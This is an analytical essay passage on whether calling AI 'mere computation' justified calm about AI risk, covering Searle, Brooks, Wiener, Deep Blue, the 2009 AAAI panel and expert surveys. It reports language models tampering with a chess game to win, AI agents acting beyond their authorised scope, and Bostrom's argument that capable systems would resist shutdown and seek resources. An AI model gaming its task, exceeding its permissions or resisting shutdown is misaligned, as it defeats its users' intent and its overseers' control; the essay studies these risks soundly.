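With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledged that they had not. It still wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize had said when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it was not changing its standard after the result. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world does not, and this is true whether people or machines play better.

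### What remains of the forecast

The modest form of the forecast, that nothing general existed yet, was true in 2014 but no longer is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests everyday work on a computer. Those are the company's own figures. In independent tests cited by TNW, Astra was level with two of Anthropic's models at programming and three points behind a third, Claude Fable 5.1. No model was best at everything, but the leading models were strong in all these fields, and nobody had built them for just one.

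Newer models have kept this breadth. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends for a user's hardest projects. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests from several fields.

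Their abilities remain uneven. TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on scientific programming and on reasoning about long documents. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. A sceptic can also argue that these models have a huge number of narrow skills, because their training text covers almost every subject. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against this because its games were meant to be new to the player, but 2D puzzles are a small sample of possible new tasks.

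The stronger claim, that AI would never become general, had little support even in 2011. The evidence for it concerned the methods of the time, so the inference fails once the methods change. Allen and Greaves did not make this claim. They accepted that a singularity might occur one day and that AI research might lead to it. Their forecast was about 2045, which is almost two decades away, so it remains open.

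However, later work has undercut one of their main premises, that engineers would first need a deep understanding of cognition. Engineers have since built broadly capable models that interpretability researchers can explain only in part. Their observation about the order of learning has held up better. They wrote that children acquire general knowledge before they specialise, whereas AI researchers had built specialised systems and then tried to combine them. Language models also learn general knowledge first. In 2019, Etzioni's institute took general language models that had already learned from large amounts of text and trained them further on science questions. Its system, Aristo, scored over 90 percent on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York State's eighth-grade science exam, less than five years after Etzioni had written that programs could not pass a fourth-grade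 test.

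## From mere computation to controllable instrument

A machine that can answer questions on every subject might still do only what its user asks. Arguments that ended with the claim that a machine which only computes will stay under control often began by redescribing an AI achievement as mere computation. In the autumn of 2014, Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks offered the public this reassurance within weeks of each other. Searle based his argument on what computers are, and Brooks on how little they could yet do.

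### Searle's argument from motives

Searle was reviewing *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Bostrom uses the word for an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field. He argued that such a machine could destroy humanity while pursuing whatever goal its makers had given it. Searle's review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", appeared in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. His argument runs:

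1. Computers have no beliefs, desires or other motives.
2. A machine could set out on its own to destroy us only if its motives were real.
3. So there is no real danger that a machine will set out on its own to destroy us.

Searle had defended something like the first premise since 1980 with the Chinese room, but the review gave a further reason. When a person adds 2 and 2, she is computing, whatever anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical states, which count as addition because people interpret them as addition. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) quotes the passage, in which Searle calls the calculator's computation "observer relative". This goes further than saying that Deep Blue only computed, since on Searle's view it did not compute unless somebody interpreted its circuits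 as computing. He again denied that it literally played chess, this time because it was not conscious of playing.

In support of the second premise, Searle agreed that nobody need care whether a computer that flies aircraft or wins at chess is conscious. But he understood the fear to be about a "maliciously motivated superintelligence", and he held that real malice requires consciousness. He allowed that people could program robots to kill everyone in sight, and that someone might one day build an artificial brain that really produces consciousness, as an artificial heart pumps blood. He said nobody yet knows how much of the brain's biochemistry it would need to reproduce.

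The political theorist Peter Levine accepted the argument in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He wrote that the best computers are no more likely to rise up than the best tables and chairs, because they don't want anything. He added that a computer will not object if people write its instructions to keep themselves in charge. But unlike a table, a chess program chooses between actions, and its choices can matter to people whether or not it wants anything.

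The argument depends on what "set out to destroy us" means. If it means acting on a felt wish to destroy us, the second premise is true almost by definition, but the conclusion rules out only destruction by a machine that feels such a wish. It could also mean choosing, without anyone's instruction, a course of action that destroys us. The conclusion would then be reassuring, but the second premise is doubtful, and Searle's remarks about malice do not support it.

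### Harm without malice

Searle's critics attacked the second premise on this wider reading. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote that Searle had things backwards, because "The danger of artificial intelligence is in its behavior". He pointed out that Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were malicious. Searle himself accepted that an unconscious computer could drive a car, and such a computer could also run someone over.

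Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. Rob Bensinger pointed this out in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. He quotes Bostrom's statement that his definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia" (felt experiences), and his footnote that whether a machine has "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentioned neither passage. Bostrom's argument requires only that the machine be goal-directed, as Deep Blue already was when playing chess.

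Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained how an objective can lead to harm without any malice. Bostrom's centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), quotes Russell's remark that "The primary concern is not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. A high-quality decision, in this sense, is one that serves the objective people gave the machine, and that objective may leave out something they care about. Russell put the problem mathematically. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

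In an invented example, a machine divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river. Its objective is to maximize the harvest, which equals ten times the square root of the water the farm receives. The machine sends all 100 units to the farm, so the harvest is 100 and the river runs dry. If it had left 19 units in the river, the harvest would have been 10 × √81, or 90. Most people would gladly give up a tenth of the harvest to keep the river, but the machine drains the river to gain that tenth because its objective includes only the harvest.

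Russell's other point was that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. Bostrom gave the example of a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More hardware would let it calculate more digits, and anyone who might switch it off threatens the calculation. Russell's claim is harder to support than the one about omitted variables. Deep Blue was goal-directed but had no tendency to protect itself, so "sufficiently capable" has to mean that the machine can represent its own survival and the people who might end it, and can act on this. Russell and Bostrom gave reasons to expect this of a very capable machine, but in 2014 there was no such machine to examine.

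The mathematician Olle Häggström granted Searle even more than the others did. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he accepted for the sake of argument that computers have no real desires. But he noted that Searle had admitted a program might in principle reproduce all of a human brain's outward behaviour. Such a program would need internal states that function like desires. Häggström called them z-desires, after the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but have no experience.

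Häggström found examples in ordinary chess programs, many of which adjust their own evaluation functions by playing fast games against themselves. A program might come to give a high score to certain pawn structures with both rooks on the same file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Deep Blue, by contrast, had needed a grandmaster to notice how it misplayed its rooks and an engineer to correct the scores. The self-adjusting program has formed a z-desire to put its rooks on the same file because that serves its z-desire to win. Learning that the desire was not real does not help an opponent who loses to the program. Häggström argued that a superintelligent machine given the task of making paperclips could similarly form a z-desire to get rid of the people who stood in its way.

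His example refutes the second premise on the wider reading, because a machine can form a new aim without any experience. But it does not show that a machine is likely to form an aim that endangers people. The chess program's new aim concerned rooks because rooks were among the few things its moves could affect. A machine that turned against people would need some knowledge of them and some way of acting on them.

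If Searle's first premise is true, his argument has consequences even without the second. A computer could not hate its makers, so films in which one does would be a poor guide to the future. The people who built and used the computer would be responsible for any harm it did. It would also have no welfare to consider. To illustrate the last point, MIRI says that people can predict how a bear will behave without knowing whether it is conscious, but that the answer affects how they ought to treat it.

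The argument also gives people a reason not to treat computers as persons. Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar, agreed in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that computers have no psychological reality. But he did not find this very reassuring, because people already behave as though computers believe and desire things. He considered this a greater danger than the prospect of really intelligent machines, and Searle's first premise could help to correct that behavior.

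### Brooks and the distance to volition

Brooks had complained about the AI effect in 2002, and he did not rely on it when he reassured readers about AI in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He claimed that nobody was close to building a computer with intentions, but never that a computer could not have them. He also claimed that worrying about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years was a mistake.

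Brooks wrote that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company iRobot, was perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world. It cleans on a schedule, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors stop detecting dirt. Yet it does not distinguish a person from any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house. To be successfully malevolent, he argued, an AI would need to understand the world directly, have hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and understand people well enough to outwit them. He thought each of these was much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight. He expected that, with spectacular luck, AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years, and that robots using it would be useful tools.

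Unlike Searle's argument, Brooks's forecast can be tested against evidence, and some of the evidence has gone against it. Brooks wrote in 2014 that no one was really trying to connect an understanding of the world like Watson's to a robot like the Roomba. In 2023, Google DeepMind described RT-2, a model that used what it had learned from text and images on the web to control a robot arm. RT-2 falls far short of the dexterity Brooks had in mind, so it does not settle his forecast, but the work began much sooner than his talk of centuries would suggest.

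Brooks's confidence also fitted badly with his own evidence. He cited a study of 95 predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found that experts had been no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. He concluded that nobody knows, yet said malevolent AI was most likely centuries away. MIRI quotes Sotala's comment that the study supports doubt in both directions, since human-level AI might come soon or take a very long time.

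Brooks was right, as Bensinger agreed, that faster computers alone would not produce a machine with intentions. But Bostrom had not claimed that they would, or that such a machine was near. Surveyed experts had given human-level AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2070. Bostrom thought such surveys put too little weight on later dates, and that the chance of its not arriving by 2075, or even 2100, was higher than 10 percent. Searle made the same mistake as Brooks when he wrote that Bostrom's book predicted intelligent computers "soon". Bensinger also wrote that a long delay would be little consolation if AI of this kind were 200 years away and a safe version 250 years away.

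In a video that The Robot Report quotes, Brooks connected the idea of AI as mere computation with the idea of AI as a controllable instrument, saying that AI systems had no intentionality and were "all very narrow tools". That phrase is reassuring largely because of the word "narrow". A program that solves one small problem has few ways to surprise its user, but the leading models are no longer narrow, so the claim that they behave as tools needs separate support.

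### The same dispute in 1960

Over half a century earlier, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), had argued that a machine's makers might fail to control it. One of his examples was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel had reported in 1959 that a program could learn in eight or ten hours to play better than its author. It was given the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, but not how much weight each should have.

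Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He was attacking the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change the machine's course. Wiener replied that people might not understand what a fast machine was doing until it was too late. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice national survival to win on points if the rules for victory did not match what the country actually wanted.

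Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. In his account, its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer has specified. The press also reported this side. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline that IBM experts considered electronic brains no threat to man's world.

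Samuel conceded much of what Bostrom later needed when he wrote of subsidiary intentions. A machine that seeks more hardware because it has the task of calculating pi has also derived a subsidiary intention from its programmer's intention. Each step can follow the rules, and the result can still be one the programmer would have forbidden. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) called the old saying a cliché that had been useful for explaining computers to beginners but had "begun to wear thin" now that programs played checkers and proved theorems.

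Wiener and Samuel also used "control" differently. Wiener meant that people should understand what a machine is doing in time to correct it, while Samuel meant that everything it did came from somebody's instructions. Both were right about the checkers program. Samuel had written every line of it but could not foresee its moves, and it put nobody at risk.

Commenting on a paper that Wiener had written in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". Twenty more years without a disaster gave Samuel some support. But he also observed that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he believed they would always be severely limited. Samuel thought these limits were disappearing and expected computers to take over many of the tasks that Wiener had considered beyond them. He still called Wiener's earlier conclusion valid, even though it rested mainly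 on those limits.

### Why Deep Blue was safe

Deep Blue's builders could not foresee its moves either, and they could seldom explain them afterwards. If being unpredictable were enough to make a machine dangerous, Deep Blue would have been dangerous. Three conditions made it safe:

1. It could output only chess moves.
2. The rules of chess fully defined winning.
3. Its operators could stop it.

Deep Blue displayed a move, and a member of IBM's team made it on the board. Whatever move its search produced, the worst Deep Blue could do was play badly, as it did in the first game when a bug made it move a rook to a useless square.

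The rules also meant that Deep Blue could not win in a way its builders would regret, because they wanted any checkmate it could reach by legal moves. Its evaluation function was only an approximate guide to winning, but the worst a misjudgement could do was lose IBM a game.

Deep Blue's operators resigned on its behalf, changed its weights between games, and finally retired it. No move available to it could have prevented this. It also took about three minutes over a typical move, so a person had plenty of time to act.

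None of these conditions follows from the fact that Deep Blue only computed. Bensinger, replying for MIRI, imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that could crush him. The machine could run the same alpha-beta search and still experience nothing. Only the effect of its output has changed. The trapped person would want to know which moves the machine tends to make and how good it is at winning, not whether it literally plays chess.

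Bensinger also describes a real case from 2012, in which faulty code in Knight Capital's trading programs made millions of unintended trading decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million before tax. At almost $10 million a minute, the firm would have lost about $49 million even if someone had noticed the fault at once and taken five minutes to stop the programs. The programs were mere computation by anyone's standard. But their outputs were real trades, the code did not do what the firm wanted, and the losses grew faster than people could react, much as Wiener had warned. The case shows that a computer needs neither intelligence nor a motive to do serious damage once the conditions that protected Kasparov's hosts are missing. It is not evidence that a machine will find a clever and harmful route to a goal, because the programs were carrying out a mistake.

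*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) reported that language models told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game instead of playing better. A model can do this only if it can affect something other than its next move, which Deep Blue could not. When tampering is possible, "win" also covers results that the user does not want. Relaxing the first condition has therefore weakened the second as well, although the rules of chess are the same as in 1997.

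A model that cheats to win at chess does not fit easily with the idea of a tool. It may have no objective beyond winning, the task its user set, but it does not act as directed, at least if the user meant a game of chess. Searle could say that it had no real wish to cheat, but the user would still not have got the game they wanted. We cannot infer from the result how often models would do this in ordinary use. The designer of a test decides what the model can access, and a developer who wanted an honest game could restrict the model to submitting moves.

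### Control as something people have to build

The best current case for treating AI as a tool does not rely on Searle's premises or on denying that AI is intelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think that AI may transform society, but they reject the picture of it as a separate species with a will of its own. In their opening, which the blog post *Arvind Narayanan & Sayash Kapoor* reprints, they call AI a tool "that we can and should remain in control of".

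They rely on institutions and design instead. They list several ways to keep a system under control, including audits, fail-safes that halt or limit it when something goes wrong, and *least privilege*, the rule that a system should get only the access its task requires. These measures would give a general system some of the protection that Deep Blue had because it could only play chess. An audit can reveal that a system has been pursuing something its users didn't want, but someone still has to specify what they do want. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan predicts that most tasks in the future will be about "specification & AI control". He compares this with the industrial revolution, which also changed the nature of nearly all work.

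Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to have time. They distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting organisations to adopt them. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators slow it down. This also bears on Bostrom's paperclip machine, because a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor jobs, so nobody would put it in charge of important ones.

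This argument is much better than Searle's because engineers can act on it and people could discover if it is wrong. It works well for a machine that is always too literal, since the fault would show early. It works less well for one that behaves properly in minor jobs and finds a harmful shortcut only when it has more access. For example, a model that can affect only its next move has no chance to tamper with a game.

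Least privilege also has a drawback that Deep Blue's builders never faced. A chess machine doesn't need to send e-mail, but people want a general assistant to read their messages, run programs and spend their money. Every permission they withhold makes it less useful, and a company whose competitors grant more permissions will be under pressure to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is most convincing for hospitals and power stations, where regulators can insist on caution, and less convincing for software that a company can put into use the day it becomes available.

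In a *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents under test had acted outside their authorised scope. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that testing is meant to find such failures, and that the remedy is tighter limits and better monitoring. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks control is impossible, but specialists had set limits for these agents, and the limits did not hold. The "can" in "can and should remain in control" therefore depends on work that developers have not yet finished. If Searle is right that agents have no real desires, that does not help developers finish it.

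## How far the habit explains what was believed about AI risk before 2015

In 2014, Searle told readers not to fear AI because computers have no motives. Similar reasoning might explain much of the calm about AI before 2015. Whenever a machine did something impressive, somebody pointed out that it only computed, so no success counted as a step towards a machine that might be general or dangerous. To support this hypothesis, we need evidence that people reasoned like this and that the reasoning affected their beliefs.

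### What would count as evidence

Texts that call Deep Blue a mere calculator and also tell readers not to worry are easy to find, but they don't show that the first claim led to the second, because the writer may have been calm for another reason. One test is to delete the claim that the machine only computes and see whether the reassurance still holds. It does in "It only calculates, and it can do nothing but play chess", since a machine that can only play chess is harmless however it works. "It only calculates, so it could never want to harm us" fails the test because it gives no other reason for thinking the machine could never want to harm us.

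The reassurance also has to concern what later machines could do, or whether people could control them. A writer who says that losing to a computer is no disgrace addresses neither question. Even a text that passes the test shows only how its writer argued. To show that it influenced other people, we would need evidence that they accepted the argument and would have been more worried without it.

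### Sorting the texts

Searle's 2014 review passes the test, because the premise that computers have no real motives is the only reason he gives to think that a machine will not set out to destroy us. Peter Levine read the review and repeated its argument with approval. Samuel had argued much the same in his 1960 reply to Wiener. IBM made the argument briefly in its 1997 statement about Deep Blue, which Humanist's *Deep Blue and human intelligence* reproduces, when it said that the machine could never be HAL and that it would not occur to Deep Blue to "try".

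Hubert Dreyfus drew a more limited conclusion from the premise. The day after the 1997 match, he said on television that it had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent in the way people are. Ten years later he told Hoekenga that brute force in a game with formal rules reveals nothing interesting about intelligence. Treating Deep Blue as progress towards intelligent machines, he said, was like treating an ape's climb up a tree as progress towards the moon. His denial that Deep Blue was a step forward depended entirely on his claim about its method. But he accepted that an intelligent machine was possible in principle, and he was not discussing whether one would be safe.

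Much of the comfort people offered in 1997 concerned human dignity. Searle recalled that when reporters asked him whether Deep Blue's victory was a tremendous blow to human dignity, he replied that his car could go faster than anyone can run. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued that consciousness depends on the biological materials of the brain and that the gap between people and their imitations would never close. These remarks might console someone who felt humiliated, but they do not show what an unconscious machine could do.

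McDermott provides the best evidence that the inference was common. Three days after the match, he wrote that many people were "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI, but he named none of them. Looking back in 2007, he said the reassuring articles had told people not to worry about computers being able to think, which is a different worry from losing control of computers.

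Other writers were reassuring about AI without relying on Searle's premise or redescribing its achievements as mere computation. *Computers checkmate human brain*, a column in the student newspaper Minnesota Daily, dismissed fears of computer mastery as "paranoid delusions" because Deep Blue only played chess, but insisted that it "still thinks its way through" its problems. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov* called the news from the match good and credited the machine with new skill in judging strategy. Daniel Hillis, a pioneer of parallel computing, predicted that people would one day build conscious machines and would "get used to it". Allen and Greaves based their 2011 argument on the difficulty of the science, and Brooks based his in 2014 mainly on how little robots could do.

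### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The field's nearest thing to an official view came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had held Korf's workshop in 1997 under its earlier name. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, among them Margaret Boden, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The panel's tasks included responding to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent computers. Nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms.

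In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described overall scepticism among the panel's members about a large-scale loss of control and about an *intelligence explosion*, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The members suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists". They also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes.

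The two chairs never gave the reasons for this comfort. They wrote that novels, films and futurists had fed the public's fears, and that AI scientists themselves found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". They contrasted this with 1975, when biology was developing so rapidly that biologists had halted some of their research. They did not mention chess or argue that machines only compute. They defined machine intelligence as computational procedures for sensing, learning, reasoning and making decisions, so they could hardly have denied that a machine was intelligent on the grounds that it was computing.

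The members did not think AI was harmless either. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reports that they agreed HAL was a long way off and generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences. But they expected robots that could kill autonomously, if these did not already exist, and worried about criminals using a speech program that could pass as human.

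The panel therefore does not support the hypothesis. Its members may have absorbed the idea of mere computation so thoroughly that they no longer stated it, but if silence counts as support, no document could count against the hypothesis.

### Alarm from the same premise

The columnist Charles Krauthammer accepted IBM's description of Deep Blue but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997), he wrote of computers in general, "They do not think. They simply calculate." He called Deep Blue's method brute force, said this was not artificial intelligence, and quoted Hoane, one of its programmers, making the same point.

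The second game frightened Krauthammer. Kasparov had steered it into a closed position, with few captures or threats to calculate, because computers usually played aimlessly in such positions. Deep Blue beat him in a style that looked human, although its builders had not tried to imitate human thought. Krauthammer concluded that enough calculation might turn into intuition, much as evolution had produced minds from neurons. He also cited Campbell's admission that nobody could know for sure why the machine had chosen a move. He thought general intelligence might take decades and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries more, but predicted that the machines would grow "ever beyond our control". He suspected that they would never have feelings, and thought this made them more terrifying.

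Krauthammer's argument has gaps. He treated Deep Blue's ability to choose different moves in the same position as an early form of the contingency that underlies free will, but a shuffled pack of cards is unpredictable too. He also treated a failure to understand the machine as a step towards losing control of it, although Deep Blue's operators could stop it at any time.

Krauthammer accepted Searle's premise, which was supposed to reassure people, and still ended up afraid, so accepting the premise was not enough to make someone calm. Ned O'Gorman also accepted it without being much reassured. McDermott and Hillis thought that machines could be intelligent, yet neither was alarmed. Among these few public figures, who are not a representative sample, people's views of computation are a poor guide to how worried they were.

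Krauthammer was blunter than most commentators but not alone. Hoekenga found fear and disappointment in much of the popular coverage of the match, so anyone who says that redescription calmed the public has to explain that coverage.

### What researchers told Müller and Bostrom

In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed opinion more systematically by sending a questionnaire to four groups (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). It asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". It then asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist and to divide 100 percent among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (an existential catastrophe). The last column adds the shares for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad".

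| Group | Invited | Replied | Even chance by (median) | Bad or extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
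| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

Only seven of the 170 respondents said the chance of such machines would never reach 50 percent. Most therefore did not expect AI to stay narrow forever, and on average they put the chance of a bad outcome at almost one in three.

The overall figure is a poor estimate of what AI researchers believed. The first two groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies, had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. People who go to a conference on artificial general intelligence are likely to take the prospect seriously. The Greek association and the most-cited authors are closer to the field as a whole, and they put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five. But that figure comes from only 55 replies, and nine out of ten of the Greek members did not answer.

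People who thought the subject foolish may also have declined to take part. Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and writing that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored "the failure of all work in AI". To find out what others like him thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. Three did, which is too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented.

Even an estimate of one chance in five suggests that redescription had not convinced the field that AI would stay harmless, but it is compatible with the comfort that Horvitz and Selman described. A researcher who expected such machines around 2050 could take the danger seriously and still see no reason to act in 2009. Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents for their reasons, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's view of computation affected the answers.

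They also reproduce the results of earlier polls. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 41 percent of 123 voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years. The polls of 2012 and 2013 asked a different question, so these answers don't necessarily show much stronger scepticism. Someone who agrees with Searle can deny that a machine will ever have every aspect of human intelligence and still expect one to do most people's jobs.

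In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. The poll took place 25 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so dismissals of Deep Blue cannot have created the view that the risk was negligible.

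### Other reasons to be calm

Many researchers had seen grand predictions about AI fail. The computer chess champion that Simon predicted arrived 30 years late, and the British government cut its support for AI after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Dreyfus gave this record of failure as his reason for refusing the questionnaire. Arel (2012), commenting on *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, saw in the panel's outlook "disappointment and frustration" that a long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove a historic mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a different lesson in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), arguing that grand promises and poor results had left people with the mistaken belief that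 they understood AI.

Disappointment, unlike redescription, explains why people who rejected the blind-search argument were also calm about AI risk. McDermott called Deep Blue a little bit intelligent, but in the same essay he wrote that there were "no big breakthroughs on the horizon" and that progress came from many small improvements.

Science fiction gave researchers another reason to keep their distance, because anyone who spoke of losing control of a machine risked sounding as if they were describing a film. Horvitz told The New York Times that technologists were "replacing religion" and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial intelligence" and "singularity" in their questions so that respondents would not associate the survey with particular groups or opinions. The stigma may have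 affected what people said more than what they believed. That would fit the fact that a panel publicly expressed comfort while survey respondents anonymously gave a bad outcome one chance in five. However, these were different people answering different questions.

Researchers also dealt daily with machines that barely worked. The New York Times opened its 2009 article with a robot that could open doors and find a socket to recharge itself, as an example of the advances that had alarmed scientists. David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, told Hoekenga that people in the field had not seen Kasparov's defeat as a test of human intellect because they were "nowhere near solving the real hard problems". He expected researchers to spend decades on vision, which every baby and cat manages. A few months after Searle and Brooks wrote, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) still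 contrasted the agile robots of films with reality.

These causes are hard to separate from redescription. An engineer who has watched a robot miss a door handle all morning will readily say that it only computes, but the remark may result from the engineer's calm about AI risk rather than cause it. McDermott's case suggests that weak machines and slow progress could keep people calm without redescription. There is no comparable case of redescription keeping a researcher calm around capable general machines, because no such machines existed before 2015.

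### The lost warning

Another possible harm of the habit, according to Yudkowsky and others, is that people who discount each success lose the warning it might have given. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two actors in the room ignored it. People look at one another to decide whether a danger is real, and a fire alarm lets them leave without fear of looking foolish. Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for people worried about general AI.

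*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* applies the point to past successes. People had proposed success at chess, go, the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation), art and driving as signs that general AI was close. Machines succeeded at each, but few people took any of these successes as a sign.

The error from ignoring a piece of evidence depends on how informative it was. Suppose that in 1997 someone gave general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 25 years, or odds of 1 to 9, and that Deep Blue's victory was 90 percent likely if general AI was that close and 80 percent likely if it was not. The victory should then have raised the odds by a factor of 0.9/0.8, to 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. Someone who dismissed the match would have had an estimate about one percentage point too low.

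Now suppose that three later successes are each three times as likely if general AI is close. If they are independent, together they multiply the original odds by 27, to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. A person who explains away all three stays at 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a habit that caused almost no error in the case of chess could cause a large one once the successes were stronger evidence.

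Hofstadter is the clearest example of someone who stopped treating an ability, in his case chess, as a sign of general intelligence. Continuing to treat it as one would have given him a false warning, because Deep Blue did not have general intelligence.

Later successes did change people's minds. *Existential risk from AI* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that he used to think superhuman AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." Rudaw reports that a panel of 40 scientists and other experts advising the United Nations warned in 2026 that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control. The AAAI panel had emphasized almost the opposite. The lost-warning claim is therefore too strong if it means that no success could ever alert anyone. The habit might still have delayed the change, but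 nobody has shown by how much.

### What nobody measured

Samuel, IBM and Searle each gave "it only computes", or something close to it, as a reason not to worry, and Dreyfus used it to deny that Deep Blue was a step towards intelligent machines. We don't know how many other people were calm for this reason, because pollsters asked when advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, but never why respondents thought so. Historians could still apply the deletion test to a large sample of articles from 1997 to 2014. Even then, they would be counting the reasons people gave in print, and a researcher may have been calm for years before writing that a machine only computes.
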